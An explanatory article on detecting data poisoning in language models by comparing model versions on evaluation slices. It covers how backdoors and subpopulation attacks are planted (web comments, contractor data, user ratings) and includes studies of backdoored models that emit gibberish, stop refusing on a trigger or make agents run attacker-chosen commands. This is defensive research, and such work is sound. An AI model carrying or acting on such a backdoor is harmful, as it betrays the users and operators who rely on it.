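# Detecting data poisoning from small anomalies in a model's internal metrics

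## How a poisoned model can keep its normal scores

Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the data a machine-learning model learns from, to change how the model behaves. A language model learns nearly everything it can do from examples, first from a vast body of text during pretraining and then from smaller sets of worked answers during fine-tuning. Anyone who can place examples in either set has some influence over the finished model, even without access to it. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, distinguish data poisoning from model poisoning, where the attacker alters the training procedure and passes on a compromised model. A victim of data poisoning ran the training itself, so it still has the data, the model and the test results to examine.

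Teams often judge a new version of a model by its aggregate score, averaged over the whole evaluation set. This is a weak check for poisoning because a competent attacker takes care not to change that score. Fendley and colleagues include "clean performance" among the measures of a successful attack, meaning that the compromised model should match the original on ordinary inputs closely enough to avoid suspicion. The defender therefore has to look for smaller signs, such as an unexplained drop on one part of an evaluation, an odd shift in how the model groups its inputs, or a sudden influx of similar prompts or ratings.

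### What the attacker may want

Some attackers simply want a worse model. Researchers call this an indiscriminate or availability attack, and it is the aim that an aggregate score is best placed to catch. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the damage grows. They trained language models with a share ε of corrupted text, trained a clean twin for each, and compared the two on clean text by perplexity, a number that rises as a model finds text harder to predict. The relative increase,

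Δ(ε) = P_poisoned(ε) / P_clean − 1,

roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ Cεᵃ. They also proved that if the training objective varies smoothly with ε around a well-behaved clean optimum, a should generically equal 2, so that a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they shifted with model size and length of training. A team therefore cannot read the poisoned share off a given loss of quality.

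A targeted attack is much narrower. The attacker picks one known input, or a short list of them, for the model to get wrong. For example, the attacker might want a spam filter to let one particular message through. The model's outputs on all other inputs should stay the same.

A subpopulation attack damages a model on one natural group of inputs and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. For example, a poisoned medical question-answering model might do well in general but badly on questions about children. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (2020) introduced this kind of attack, and *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes it as more realistic than either wrecking the whole model or flipping a single answer. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions in advance. *Fragile Giants* (2024) distinguishes subpopulation attacks, which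 aim at a distribution, from targeted attacks, which aim at a fixed set of points.

A backdoor is poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which can be a word, phrase or pattern. Without the trigger, the model answers normally. *Fragile Giants* classifies backdoors as targeted attacks, while NIST, the US standards institute, gave them their own category in its 2023 taxonomy. The separate category is more useful for detection because a test set might by chance contain a known input that an attack targets, but it almost never contains a secret trigger.

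### How the data gets in

Operators replace a deployed model from time to time with a retrained or fine-tuned version, and tampered data can enter with each update.

Text from the public web is the largest source and the hardest to vet. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of it an outsider could reach through comment sections. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then swapped test text into stored copies of such pages and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps of a current open training corpus. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that an outsider could reach about 0.13% of documents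 this way, roughly twice Wikipedia's share of the same corpus (0.067%). The filters removed most of the planted text, but they removed ordinary comments at nearly the same rate (7.2% passed), which suggests that they were filtering out comment pages in general rather than detecting the tampering.

Companies also buy data, or pay contractors to write it, mainly for fine-tuning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could infiltrate a contractor, but that the feasibility of doing this in practice has been studied less than tampering with the web. Ready-made fine-tuning sets also come from public repositories such as Hugging Face, which hosts over 100,000 datasets according to Fendley and colleagues. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) assumes instead that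 the data used after pretraining is usually private and safe. How well that assumption holds will differ from company to company.

Users are the remaining possible source of poisoned data. When an operator trains a model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or on saved conversations, every account holder contributes training data. Researchers have shown that poisoned preference data can plant a backdoor in a model.

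### Where a team can measure something

There are four places to measure between these sources and the users: the incoming data, the model's internal representations, its evaluation results and its live traffic. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) groups existing defences by when they act. Some remove suspicious samples before training, some limit their influence during training, and some examine the finished model, usually with a small set of data known to be clean.

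A team can screen incoming data before any model has learned from it. Counting and searching help, but comparing millions of texts by meaning requires turning them into numbers. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs have embeddings that lie close together. "How do I reset my password?" and "I can't log in" would have nearby embeddings, and a cake recipe's would be far from both. An *encoder* is a model that computes embeddings, such as a small network that turns every customer message into a list of 768 numbers. A *cluster* is a group of embeddings that lie closer to one another than to the rest, as the embeddings of several hundred messages about late refunds would.

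The team can also use the suspect model itself as an encoder, since it computes an internal representation of every input. Poisoned examples may have representations that are distinct from those of clean examples, even when their wording looks ordinary. Clusters in these representations can also identify the natural groups that a subpopulation attack might target, and *Fragile Giants* defines its groups partly in this way.

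The team already has evaluation results for every update. It can examine them in more detail by separately scoring a *slice*, a defined subset of evaluation items, such as the Portuguese questions in a multilingual test. A slice score means little without a *baseline*, the earlier data or model version against which the team compares a new measurement, such as last month's model run on the same Portuguese questions.

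Traffic is what users send once the model is running, and it changes all the time without any tampering. *Drift* is a change over time in the data or in the model's representations, whatever its cause. For example, a general assistant gets more prompts about tax in the weeks before a filing deadline.

### The arithmetic of averaging

Suppose an evaluation set divides into k slices that do not overlap. Slice i holds a share wᵢ of the items, and the model answers a fraction aᵢ of them correctly. The aggregate score is

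A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ.

As long as the test set stays the same, a change Δaᵢ on one slice changes the aggregate score by wᵢ × Δaᵢ. If a slice holds 1% of the items and loses 50 points, the aggregate falls by 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 points. In a test of 10,000 questions, that means 50 more wrong answers, all among the same 100 questions, and an aggregate that falls from, say, 80.0% to 79.5%. If the same update also makes the model half a point better on the other 9,900 questions, the aggregate stays at 80.0%.

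The four kinds of attack affect the aggregate differently. An availability attack lowers every aᵢ, so the aggregate shows the full loss. A targeted attack on one question lowers the score on a 10,000-question test by a hundredth of a point, and only if the test includes that question. The rarer the group targeted by a subpopulation attack, the less the aggregate falls. For a backdoor, the relevant slice is the inputs that contain the trigger. An ordinary test set has none of these, so the slice has zero weight and even total failure on it leaves the aggregate unchanged. Cutting the same test set into finer slices does not help, since none of them contains the trigger.

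Poisoned models have scored about the same as clean ones on standard benchmarks. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, and compared it with the clean original on eight benchmarks. The largest difference was 1.0 point, on a logic test called LogiQA. When they re-ran the clean model on LogiQA, its score differed from the published figure by 1.5 points, so the variation between two runs of the same model was larger than the difference between the poisoned and clean models. Hu and colleagues found a benchmark average of 58.5% for their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the clean one. After further training to operate a command line, the poisoned models chose the right opening of a command 67.2% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the clean model, and got the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 11.9%.

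### The 250-document study

Hidden damage would be less of a concern if causing it took a conspicuous amount of data. Earlier research on pretraining generally expressed the amount needed as a percentage of the training set, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an implausible amount of text. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich reported that a percentage was the wrong measure of the data needed for the attacks they tried.

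They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, to separate the effect of data volume from that of model size. They ran each of the 24 configurations three times, which produced 72 models.

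The attack used a crude backdoor, meant to make the model produce gibberish when it encountered the trigger. According to Anthropic, the team gave each model 300 clean text excerpts, with and without the trigger appended, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. An increase of 50 in perplexity already meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, every model size finished training with an increase of more than 200, while with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The perplexity curves for the different sizes were close together, especially at 500 documents, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

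The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to stop refusing requests when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

Because the number of poisoned documents is fixed, their share of the training text shrinks as the corpus grows. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one. A random sample of a million tokens from the larger set would contain, on average, fewer than two poisoned tokens, or about a thousandth of one poisoned document. Spot checks are therefore close to useless, and they get worse as more text is added. Methods that look for similarities between documents have a somewhat better chance, because the 250 documents still have something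 in common however large the corpus is. Anthropic also points out that the defender has an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the model.

Anthropic's study taught models to produce gibberish, which is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant for more harmful behaviour or for models above 13 billion parameters. The team also tested a backdoor that switched the model's language, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. In a supplementary experiment, the team's pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

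### What work in 2026 has added

Hu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later clean training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, poisoned at most 0.1% of the text, and then put every model through a clean training pipeline that made it an agent able to run commands on a computer. The backdoor, which made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker, survived. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, and the 0.6-billion model did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string, the 4-billion model's rate was only 10.5%. The poisoned models never issued the command on ordinary command-line prompts.

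The same experiments suggest that 250 documents is not a general threshold. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison from the full dose to 2,500 documents, the success rate fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4% in matching runs with the rare string. They did only one run at each of the lower doses, so the exact figures are uncertain, but ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study produced a much weaker backdoor for a more complicated behavior.

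It is also unclear whether poisoning persists more in larger models. Graf and colleagues biased models towards one of two competing companies by adding comment-style text to their pretraining data, and the bias faded more in larger models. After clean fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the effect, while a 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%. Hu and colleagues saw the opposite. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and neither tested models above 4 billion parameters, so we can infer little from their results about the largest models now in service.

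In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a backdoor appeared only after clean data was added to the poisoned data. A model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, with no German in the lists. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 clean lists written for other users, the copy answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned set, so the model learns to tie the behaviour to the name only when the training data also includes clean examples of the same task without the name. The effect still required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and the added data had to resemble the poison in task and format. A team that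 vets a purchased batch by training a small test model on that batch alone could therefore see nothing wrong and still end up with a backdoor once the batch is added to the rest of the training set.

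## Measuring a drop on one slice of an evaluation

When the score on one slice falls after an update, the team has to work out whether the drop is real or due to chance.

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) judge a slice of related items together rather than one item at a time, because a single failure means little. A language model's outputs vary, and a new version can improve overall while failing on items that the old version got right.

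The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the slices before looking at the new version's results.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same items, with the same prompts, settings and grading.
3. In each slice, count the items that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and work out how likely such an uneven split would be by chance.
4. Apply a stricter threshold to allow for the number of slices.
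5. Test any suspicious slice again on fresh items.

### Choosing the slices

The simplest slices group test items by known attributes, such as language, topic or length. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) defines a slice as a combination of attribute values, for example "country is Germany and gender is male". In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model's average loss, a measure of error, was 0.35 over 30,000 people and 0.56 over the roughly 400 with doctorates.

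Test sets for language models often lack such labels, but another language model can add them. With SemSlicer, the tool presented in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a user describes a slice in words and a language model labels the items that belong to it. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024), a strong model writes a step-by-step solution to each item and names the skill behind each step, at several levels of detail. Broad skills cover more items and so give steadier scores, but a broad slice also dilutes the damage when poisoning affects only a narrow group within it. If an attack makes the model fail 20 items in a slice of 200, the slice's score drops by at most 10 percentage points.

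Teams can also write test suites by hand. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method in which a team lists the abilities a model should have and writes tests for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes the three types of CheckList test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples of one behaviour. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as changing a person's name in a restaurant review. A directional test makes a change that should move the answer in a known direction, such as adding a complaint about the food. In a user study, practitioners with CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. A hand-written suite can cover groups that are rare in standard benchmarks, such as questions about children's medicine doses, but only if someone thinks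 to include them.

Automatic slice discovery looks for groups with many errors without anyone naming the groups in advance. Slice Finder, the tool from Chung and colleagues, searches combinations of attributes from the broadest down. It compares the loss on each slice S with the loss on the remaining items S′, and requires both statistical significance and a minimum effect size,

φ = √2 × (loss on S − loss on S′) / √(σ_S² + σ_S′²),

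where the σ² terms are the variances of the losses in the two groups. An effect size of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. To compare two versions of a model, the team uses the new version's loss minus the old version's loss on each item.

Slice Finder uses shortcuts that can miss the worst slices. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, replaced them with an exact search for the slices with the highest score,

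score = α(ē_S/ē − 1) − (1 − α)(n/|S| − 1),

where ē_S is the average error on the slice, ē is the average error on all n items, |S| is the size of the slice and α sets how much weight the errors get relative to size. The formula favours large slices, and that is a drawback when looking for poisoning. By default SliceLine also ignores slices smaller than 32 items or 1% of the data, whichever is larger. In an evaluation of 40,000 items it would skip every slice of fewer than 400. If the team lowered that limit and set α to 0.95, a slice of 200 items would still need an error rate about 11.5 times the average to score above zero. Tools of this kind look for problems big enough to affect overall quality, whereas a careful attacker picks a group too small to do so.

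Free text has no columns of attributes, so other tools work with embeddings. *Domino* (2022) clusters items using both their embeddings and the evaluated model's errors. Its embeddings place images and text in the same space, so it can describe each slice in words.

Several newer methods are for language models. *EvalTree* (2025) arranges a benchmark into a tree of capabilities, each described in words, and picks out the branches with statistically low scores. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) have a person confirm whether selected errors belong together. In tests on toxic comments, their best methods reached competitive accuracy on several slices using 2–10% of the slice labels.

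Muse and colleagues work with the logs of an agent that fixes software bugs. They search for slices of similar tasks on which the old version mostly succeeds or mostly fails, run a few tasks from each slice on the new version, and rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. Their ranking beat a random order, the only alternative they compared it with. Running a few tasks per slice saves money, but the sample could easily miss a small poisoned group inside an otherwise unaffected slice.

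Most of these methods find where a model is weak, but even untampered models have weak spots. To check for poisoning, the team should therefore search for groups of examples where the new version does worse than the old one.

### Whether people can use discovered slices

A discovery algorithm returns a set of items, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects and ran two discovery algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, on its results, with random samples of the model's mistakes as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students with some machine-learning experience each looked at 12 slices, with 20 images per slice, and described the group on which they thought the model did badly.

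The researchers then collected other images that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on that type of object overall. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The share of correct descriptions was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only the difference between Domino and the random mistakes was statistically significant.

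A slice that looked coherent was no more likely to lead to a correct description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the participant's description, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the failures within a group and leave out its successes. For example, if the model fails on a few photographs of broccoli on pizza, an algorithm may show those few together even though the model recognises most broccoli on pizza. Three participants saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' slices.

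This was a small study of images that did not compare model versions, so its percentages may not carry over to language models, but the problem it found probably does. A team that interprets a discovered slice as "questions about Portuguese tax law" should write down that description, collect new questions that fit it, and score both model versions on them.

### Comparing the two versions item by item

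Suppose a team's evaluation has 40,000 items, split into 200 slices of 200. After an update, the score on one slice falls from 90% (180 correct answers) to 82% (164). If gains and losses on the other slices cancel out, the aggregate score falls by 16 correct answers in 40,000, or 0.04 percentage points.

A score on 200 items is an estimate, since another 200 items of the same kind would give a slightly different one. The standard error measures how large that variation typically is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for items that are either right or wrong:

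SE = √(a(1 − a)/n),

where a is the accuracy and n the number of items. For the slice in the example it is 2.1 points at 90% and 2.7 points at 82%. If the two scores came from separate sets of items, the standard error of their difference would be √(2.1² + 2.7²), or about 3.4 points. The 8-point drop would then have a p-value of about 0.02. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two versions were in fact equally good.

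Both versions answered the same items, however, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends analysing the difference on each item, which removes much of the noise. For right-or-wrong items the standard method is McNemar's test, from 1947. It uses two counts:

- b, the items that the old version got right and the new version got wrong
- c, the items that the old version got wrong and the new version got right

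The test ignores items on which the two versions had the same result. If the versions are equally good, each changed item is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin. When b is larger than c, the exact p-value is

p = 2 × P(X ≥ b), where X ~ Binomial(b + c, ½).

In the example, 22 items went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The chance of 22 or more heads in 28 tosses of a fair coin is 0.0019, and doubling it gives p = 0.0037. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, leave out the doubling because they look only for drops. Leaving it out makes the test more sensitive to drops, but the team has to decide to do so before seeing the results.

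The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Kübler and colleagues developed their test to check whether compression had damaged a model, and tried it on several compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using about 25,000 items. One version changed the result on 8.7% of items with no loss of accuracy. Another changed 9.0% and lost 0.79 points of accuracy (p = 0.00002). Flagging every update that changed many items would not have distinguished between the two.

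The coin-toss reasoning assumes that the items are independent. Often they aren't, for example when ten questions refer to the same passage or when one template produces fifty test sentences. Miller corrects the standard error by adding a term for each pair of items in the same group:

SE²_grouped = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in a group, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over all such pairs in both orders. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. Slices are especially prone to this problem because their items are similar by design. If the 22 lost items in the example came from four templates, the evidence would be much weaker than p = 0.0037 suggests.

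The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, is less reliable on small slices because it relies on an approximation that needs a large number of items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that with 100 items this interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one instead. If a model gets all 20 items in a slice right, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the score were certain, while the Wilson interval runs from about 84% to 100%. The exact form of McNemar's test does not use the approximation, so it is valid on small slices as long as the items are independent.

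### Correcting for the number of slices

Because the team tested 200 slices, a p-value of 0.0037 on one of them is less convincing than it would be from a single test. If none of the slices had really changed, about 10 would still look significant at the 5% level by chance, or slightly fewer with the exact test. Chung and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one false positive is already 34% with eight tests. With 200 independent tests, it is above 99.9%.

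The Benjamini-Hochberg correction sets a threshold that depends on how many slices have small p-values. The team sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/m) × q.

It then flags the k slices with the smallest p-values. If the tests are independent, on average at most a share q of the flagged slices will be false discoveries. If no slice has really changed, every flag is false, and the chance of any flag is at most q. In that case, when q is 0.05, the false alarm rate, meaning the share of clean updates that the check wrongly flags, is at most 5%.

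With 200 slices and q = 0.05, a slice flagged on its own needs a p-value of at most 0.05/200 = 0.00025. The p-value in the example is about 15 times that. The correction would flag that slice only along with at least 14 others, because the threshold doesn't reach 0.0037 until the fifteenth rank. The correction therefore suits updates that damage many slices at once. A subpopulation attack usually damages only one or a few slices, so their p-values have to meet the strictest thresholds.

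Slice Finder limits false discoveries with alpha-investing, which can test a stream of slices as the search produces them. Sagadeeva and Boehm make no formal correction, arguing that large minimum slice sizes and manual inspection make false discoveries unlikely. That argument is weaker for a team that deliberately tests small slices.

Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test, which simulates updates with no real change and records the worst task result in each. In their synthetic experiments, it was the most sensitive of three methods when only one task had got worse, while pooling all the items worked best when the damage was widespread. In the example, if the other slices have about as many changed items, up to 31% of clean updates would contain at least one slice with a drop as extreme as this one.

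### The smallest drop a slice can show

Before relying on a slice, a team should work out how large a drop it could detect. A simplified version of Miller's formula for paired comparisons is

δ ≈ (z₁ + z₂) × √(f/n),

where δ is the smallest drop the test would usually detect, f is the share of items whose result changes between versions, and n is the number of items. The value of z₁ depends on the threshold. It is 1.96 for a two-sided 5% test and 3.66 for a threshold of 0.00025. To detect a real drop 80% of the time, z₂ is 0.84. The table uses f = 14%, as in the example, where 28 of 200 items changed.

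| Items in the slice | Smallest drop, one slice tested at 5% | Smallest drop, threshold of 0.00025 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 7.4 points | 11.9 points |
| 400 | 5.2 points | 8.4 points |
| 1,000 | 3.3 points | 5.3 points |
| 5,000 | 1.5 points | 2.4 points |

A real 8-point drop on a 200-item slice would therefore pass the corrected threshold only about a quarter of the time. Small slices also limit which drops can pass at all, because even if every changed item is a loss, at least 13 items must change to bring the p-value below 0.00025. That is 6.5% of a 200-item slice but 26% of a 50-item slice.

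Halving δ takes four times as many items. Running each item several times and averaging the results can take less effort. In an example with 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten answers per question instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, reports a similar gain for HumanEval, a coding test of 164 problems. Comparing two models without pairing or averaging requires a difference of 11 points. Either technique alone reduces this to 8, and both together reduce it to between 2 and 4. Averaged results are not simply right or wrong, so the team has to replace McNemar's test with the standard error of the paired differences or a permutation test.

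Kübler and colleagues suggest another way to reduce computation: dropping questions whose result never changes. They ran a model ten times on the 12,032 questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark with some randomness added, and 5,604 of them gave the same result every time. Dropping these nearly halved the computation, and the remaining questions still contained 86% of the changes caused by one compressed version of the model. This makes sense for compression, which mostly affects answers the model was already unsure of. It is riskier for poisoning, because an attack can break answers that the clean model always got right, and the method removes those questions.

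### Repeating the test on fresh items

The team in the example now has a slice that looks bad but misses the corrected threshold. The team could relax the threshold to 0.004 so that this slice meets it, but on average up to 0.8 unchanged slices per update would meet it too, and the team would learn nothing new about the original slice.

Testing another 200 items from the same slice gives much better evidence. Because the team is now testing only one slice, chosen in advance, it can use the ordinary 5% threshold and the one-sided test. The second test will detect a real 8-point drop about 90% of the time and will wrongly flag an unchanged slice at most 5% of the time.

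Fresh items also give a fairer estimate of the size of the drop. The worst of 200 slices usually ranks last partly because of bad luck on its particular items, so the first measurement tends to exaggerate the drop. The team should plan for a smaller drop the second time. If the true drop is 4 points and the share of changed items stays at 14%, 200 fresh items would detect the drop less than half the time, while 600 would detect it more than 80% of the time.

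Rerunning the original items many times is less useful than testing on new ones. Wang distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Rerunning removes only prediction noise. Suppose two models each repeat their own answers on every run, and on 100 true-or-false questions one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun will show the same 2-point gap, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse it.

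The new items have to come from the same source or follow the same written definition as the old ones, and whoever collects them should not see either model's answers. The easiest way to do this is to hold back part of each slice from the start. A drop that reappears on the new items is very likely real, although harmless updates can also cause real drops.

### Faults that imitate a drop

Fresh items do not help if the measurement itself changed between the two model versions. Most such changes are easy to find by rerunning the old model under the new conditions.

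*Sampling randomness* affects every evaluation. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, and their results can vary even when this is turned off. Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same command and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3% of the results changed. Changing the hardware or the software that runs the model raised this to as much as 2.8%. The results change because computers round as they add long lists of numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a slice of 200 items, about three to six results would change. Models that reason at length before answering can vary more, and Kübler and colleagues cite a study that found differences of up to 9 points in accuracy. Running the old version twice shows how much of this noise a particular evaluation has.

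*A changed prompt template*, the fixed text around each question that includes the instructions and the required answer format, can distort scores more. If a new template asks the model to explain itself first, a program that looks for a letter at the start of the answer will mark correct answers wrong. The loss will fall mainly on the multiple-choice slices and could look like an attack on one group. Kübler and colleagues left a mathematics test out of their results for a 70-billion-parameter model because a mismatch in reading the answers had brought even the original model's score close to zero. The software that runs the model can also lower scores. One compressed version of the same model scored 17.7%, compared with 57.2% for the original, but a spot check with different software found a much smaller drop. Scoring the old model with the new template and software shows whether the model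 or the set-up caused the drop.

*A changed automated grader* can lower scores even when the answers are no worse. Teams often use a second language model to grade free-text answers, and its supplier may update it without much notice. The new grader might, for example, mark down short answers and so lower the score on a slice of simple factual questions. The team should keep the full answers from both versions of the model being tested and regrade them all with the same grader.

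*Faulty or leaked test items* are harder to spot because they stay the same from one run to the next. If the answer key is wrong, a model that has learned the right answer loses a point. The best check is to read the items the new model lost, and the example has only 22. Leaked items are test questions that the old model saw during training. If the team removes them from the next version's training data, the score falls because the new model can no longer rely on memory. The team can detect this by testing both versions on fresh items. The old model will score much better on the original items than on the fresh ones, and the two versions will score about the same on the fresh ones.

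## What slice results have revealed and missed

A subpopulation attack should cause a large drop in performance on one group and very little elsewhere, so a slice comparison should be able to detect it. Most of the evidence on the size of that drop comes from experiments between 2020 and 2024 on small classifiers, models that choose one label from a short list. Language models write free text, so the older results are a better guide to where the damage occurs than to how much to expect in a current system.

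### Damage inside and outside the group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues proposed two measures of damage in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, which they first posted in 2020. Let f be a model trained on clean data and f_p a model trained on the same data plus the poison. A function F gives each input x the value 1 if it belongs to the targeted group and 0 if it does not. Then

target damage = E[𝟙(f_p(x) ≠ y) − 𝟙(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 1]

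collateral damage = E[𝟙(f_p(x) ≠ y) − 𝟙(f(x) ≠ y) | F(x) = 0],

where y is the correct label, 𝟙(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over inputs. Target damage is the rise in the error rate inside the group, and collateral damage is the rise outside it. If the group makes up a share w of the test set, the aggregate score falls by

w × target damage + (1 − w) × collateral damage.

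The team defined some groups by annotations, such as race and age band, and others by dividing a trained model's internal representations of the data into 100 clusters. The attack added examples from the chosen group with a wrong label. The simulated attacker never saw the training data, only a separate sample of the same kind. The team measured the damage on new test items.

The four datasets were CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), UTKFace (faces, which the models sorted by gender), IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) and UCI Adult (census records, with income above or below $50,000). The table shows results for clusters when the attacker added as many poisoned examples as the cluster had members in the training data. Damage is in percentage points, and the averages cover the five worst-hit clusters.

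| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy | Average group size | Average target damage | Damage to worst group | Average collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, large network | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 | 73.8 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10, small network | 80.3% | 121 | 32.7 | 34.8 | 1.4 |
| UTKFace, all layers trained | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 2.9 |
| UTKFace, last layer trained | 84.6% | 48 | 13.2 | 22.2 | 0.3 |
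| IMDB, all of BERT trained | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| IMDB, BERT partly trained | 88.9% | 171 | 2.9 | 4.9 | −0.3 |
| UCI Adult, small network | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 | 37.5 | 1.4 |

In the worst case, the error rate on a CIFAR-10 group rose by about 74 points. The paper's introduction gives the number of poisoned images as 126, while its results table lists a group of 144. Either figure is between 0.5% and 0.6% of the 25,000 training images. On UTKFace, an average of 38 poisoned faces per group raised the error rate on five groups by 38.5 points each, and half as many raised it by 24.4 points.

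The attack was much less effective on film reviews. The team used BERT, an early language model with 110 million parameters. When they trained only its last block and the final classifying layer, five groups lost an average of 2.9 points. Doubling the poison raised that average to 6.1, although one group lost 20.3. When they trained all of BERT with the doubled poison, five groups lost an average of 30.3 points and the worst group lost 50.6. The team attacked only ten clusters at each of three confidence levels to save computing time, so other groups of reviews may have been easier to damage.

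These attacks lowered aggregate accuracy, mostly through small losses outside the targeted group. The five UTKFace groups each held about 0.5% of the data. If the test set had the same mix, the average loss of 38.5 points inside the group would lower the aggregate by about 0.2 points (0.005 × 38.5), and the collateral damage would lower it by another 2.9. A fall from 96.3% to about 93.2% would worry most teams, but they couldn't tell from it which group to look at. For the large CIFAR-10 network, the same calculation gives a fall of 1.7 points, of which 1.3 come from outside the group. Some of this collateral damage may be the difference between two training runs. There was almost no collateral damage on film reviews.

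Slices matching the attacked groups would have exposed most of this damage. A CIFAR-10 group of average size would have about 70 images in the 10,000-image test set, so a 61.6-point drop in accuracy would add over 40 errors. A UTKFace group would have only about 33 test faces and 13 new errors, the minimum needed to pass the threshold corrected for 200 slices.

A team with only ready-made demographic slices would have had a harder time detecting the attack, because it did more damage to clusters than to demographic groups. At double dose on UCI Adult, accuracy fell by 66.7 points in the worst-hit cluster, compared with 25 points in the worst-hit group defined by education, race and gender. Some demographic groups still had large losses. Accuracy for Black women with a high-school education fell from 91.4% to 76.7%. On UTKFace, accuracy for people aged 60 or over in the combined Latino and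 Middle Eastern category fell from 100% to 60%, even though the model received only pixels and no demographic labels.

The damage also depended on how the clusters were made. The five worst-hit groups lost an average of 18.7 points when the team clustered CIFAR-10 by raw pixels, and 32.7 when it used the last layer of the small network. In another test, the simulated attacker built its clusters with a different network from the victim's, and the average damage to the large network fell from 61.6 points to about 16. For a defender, this suggests clustering test items by the representations of the model under test, since an unrelated encoder would probably group them differently and make the drop harder to see.

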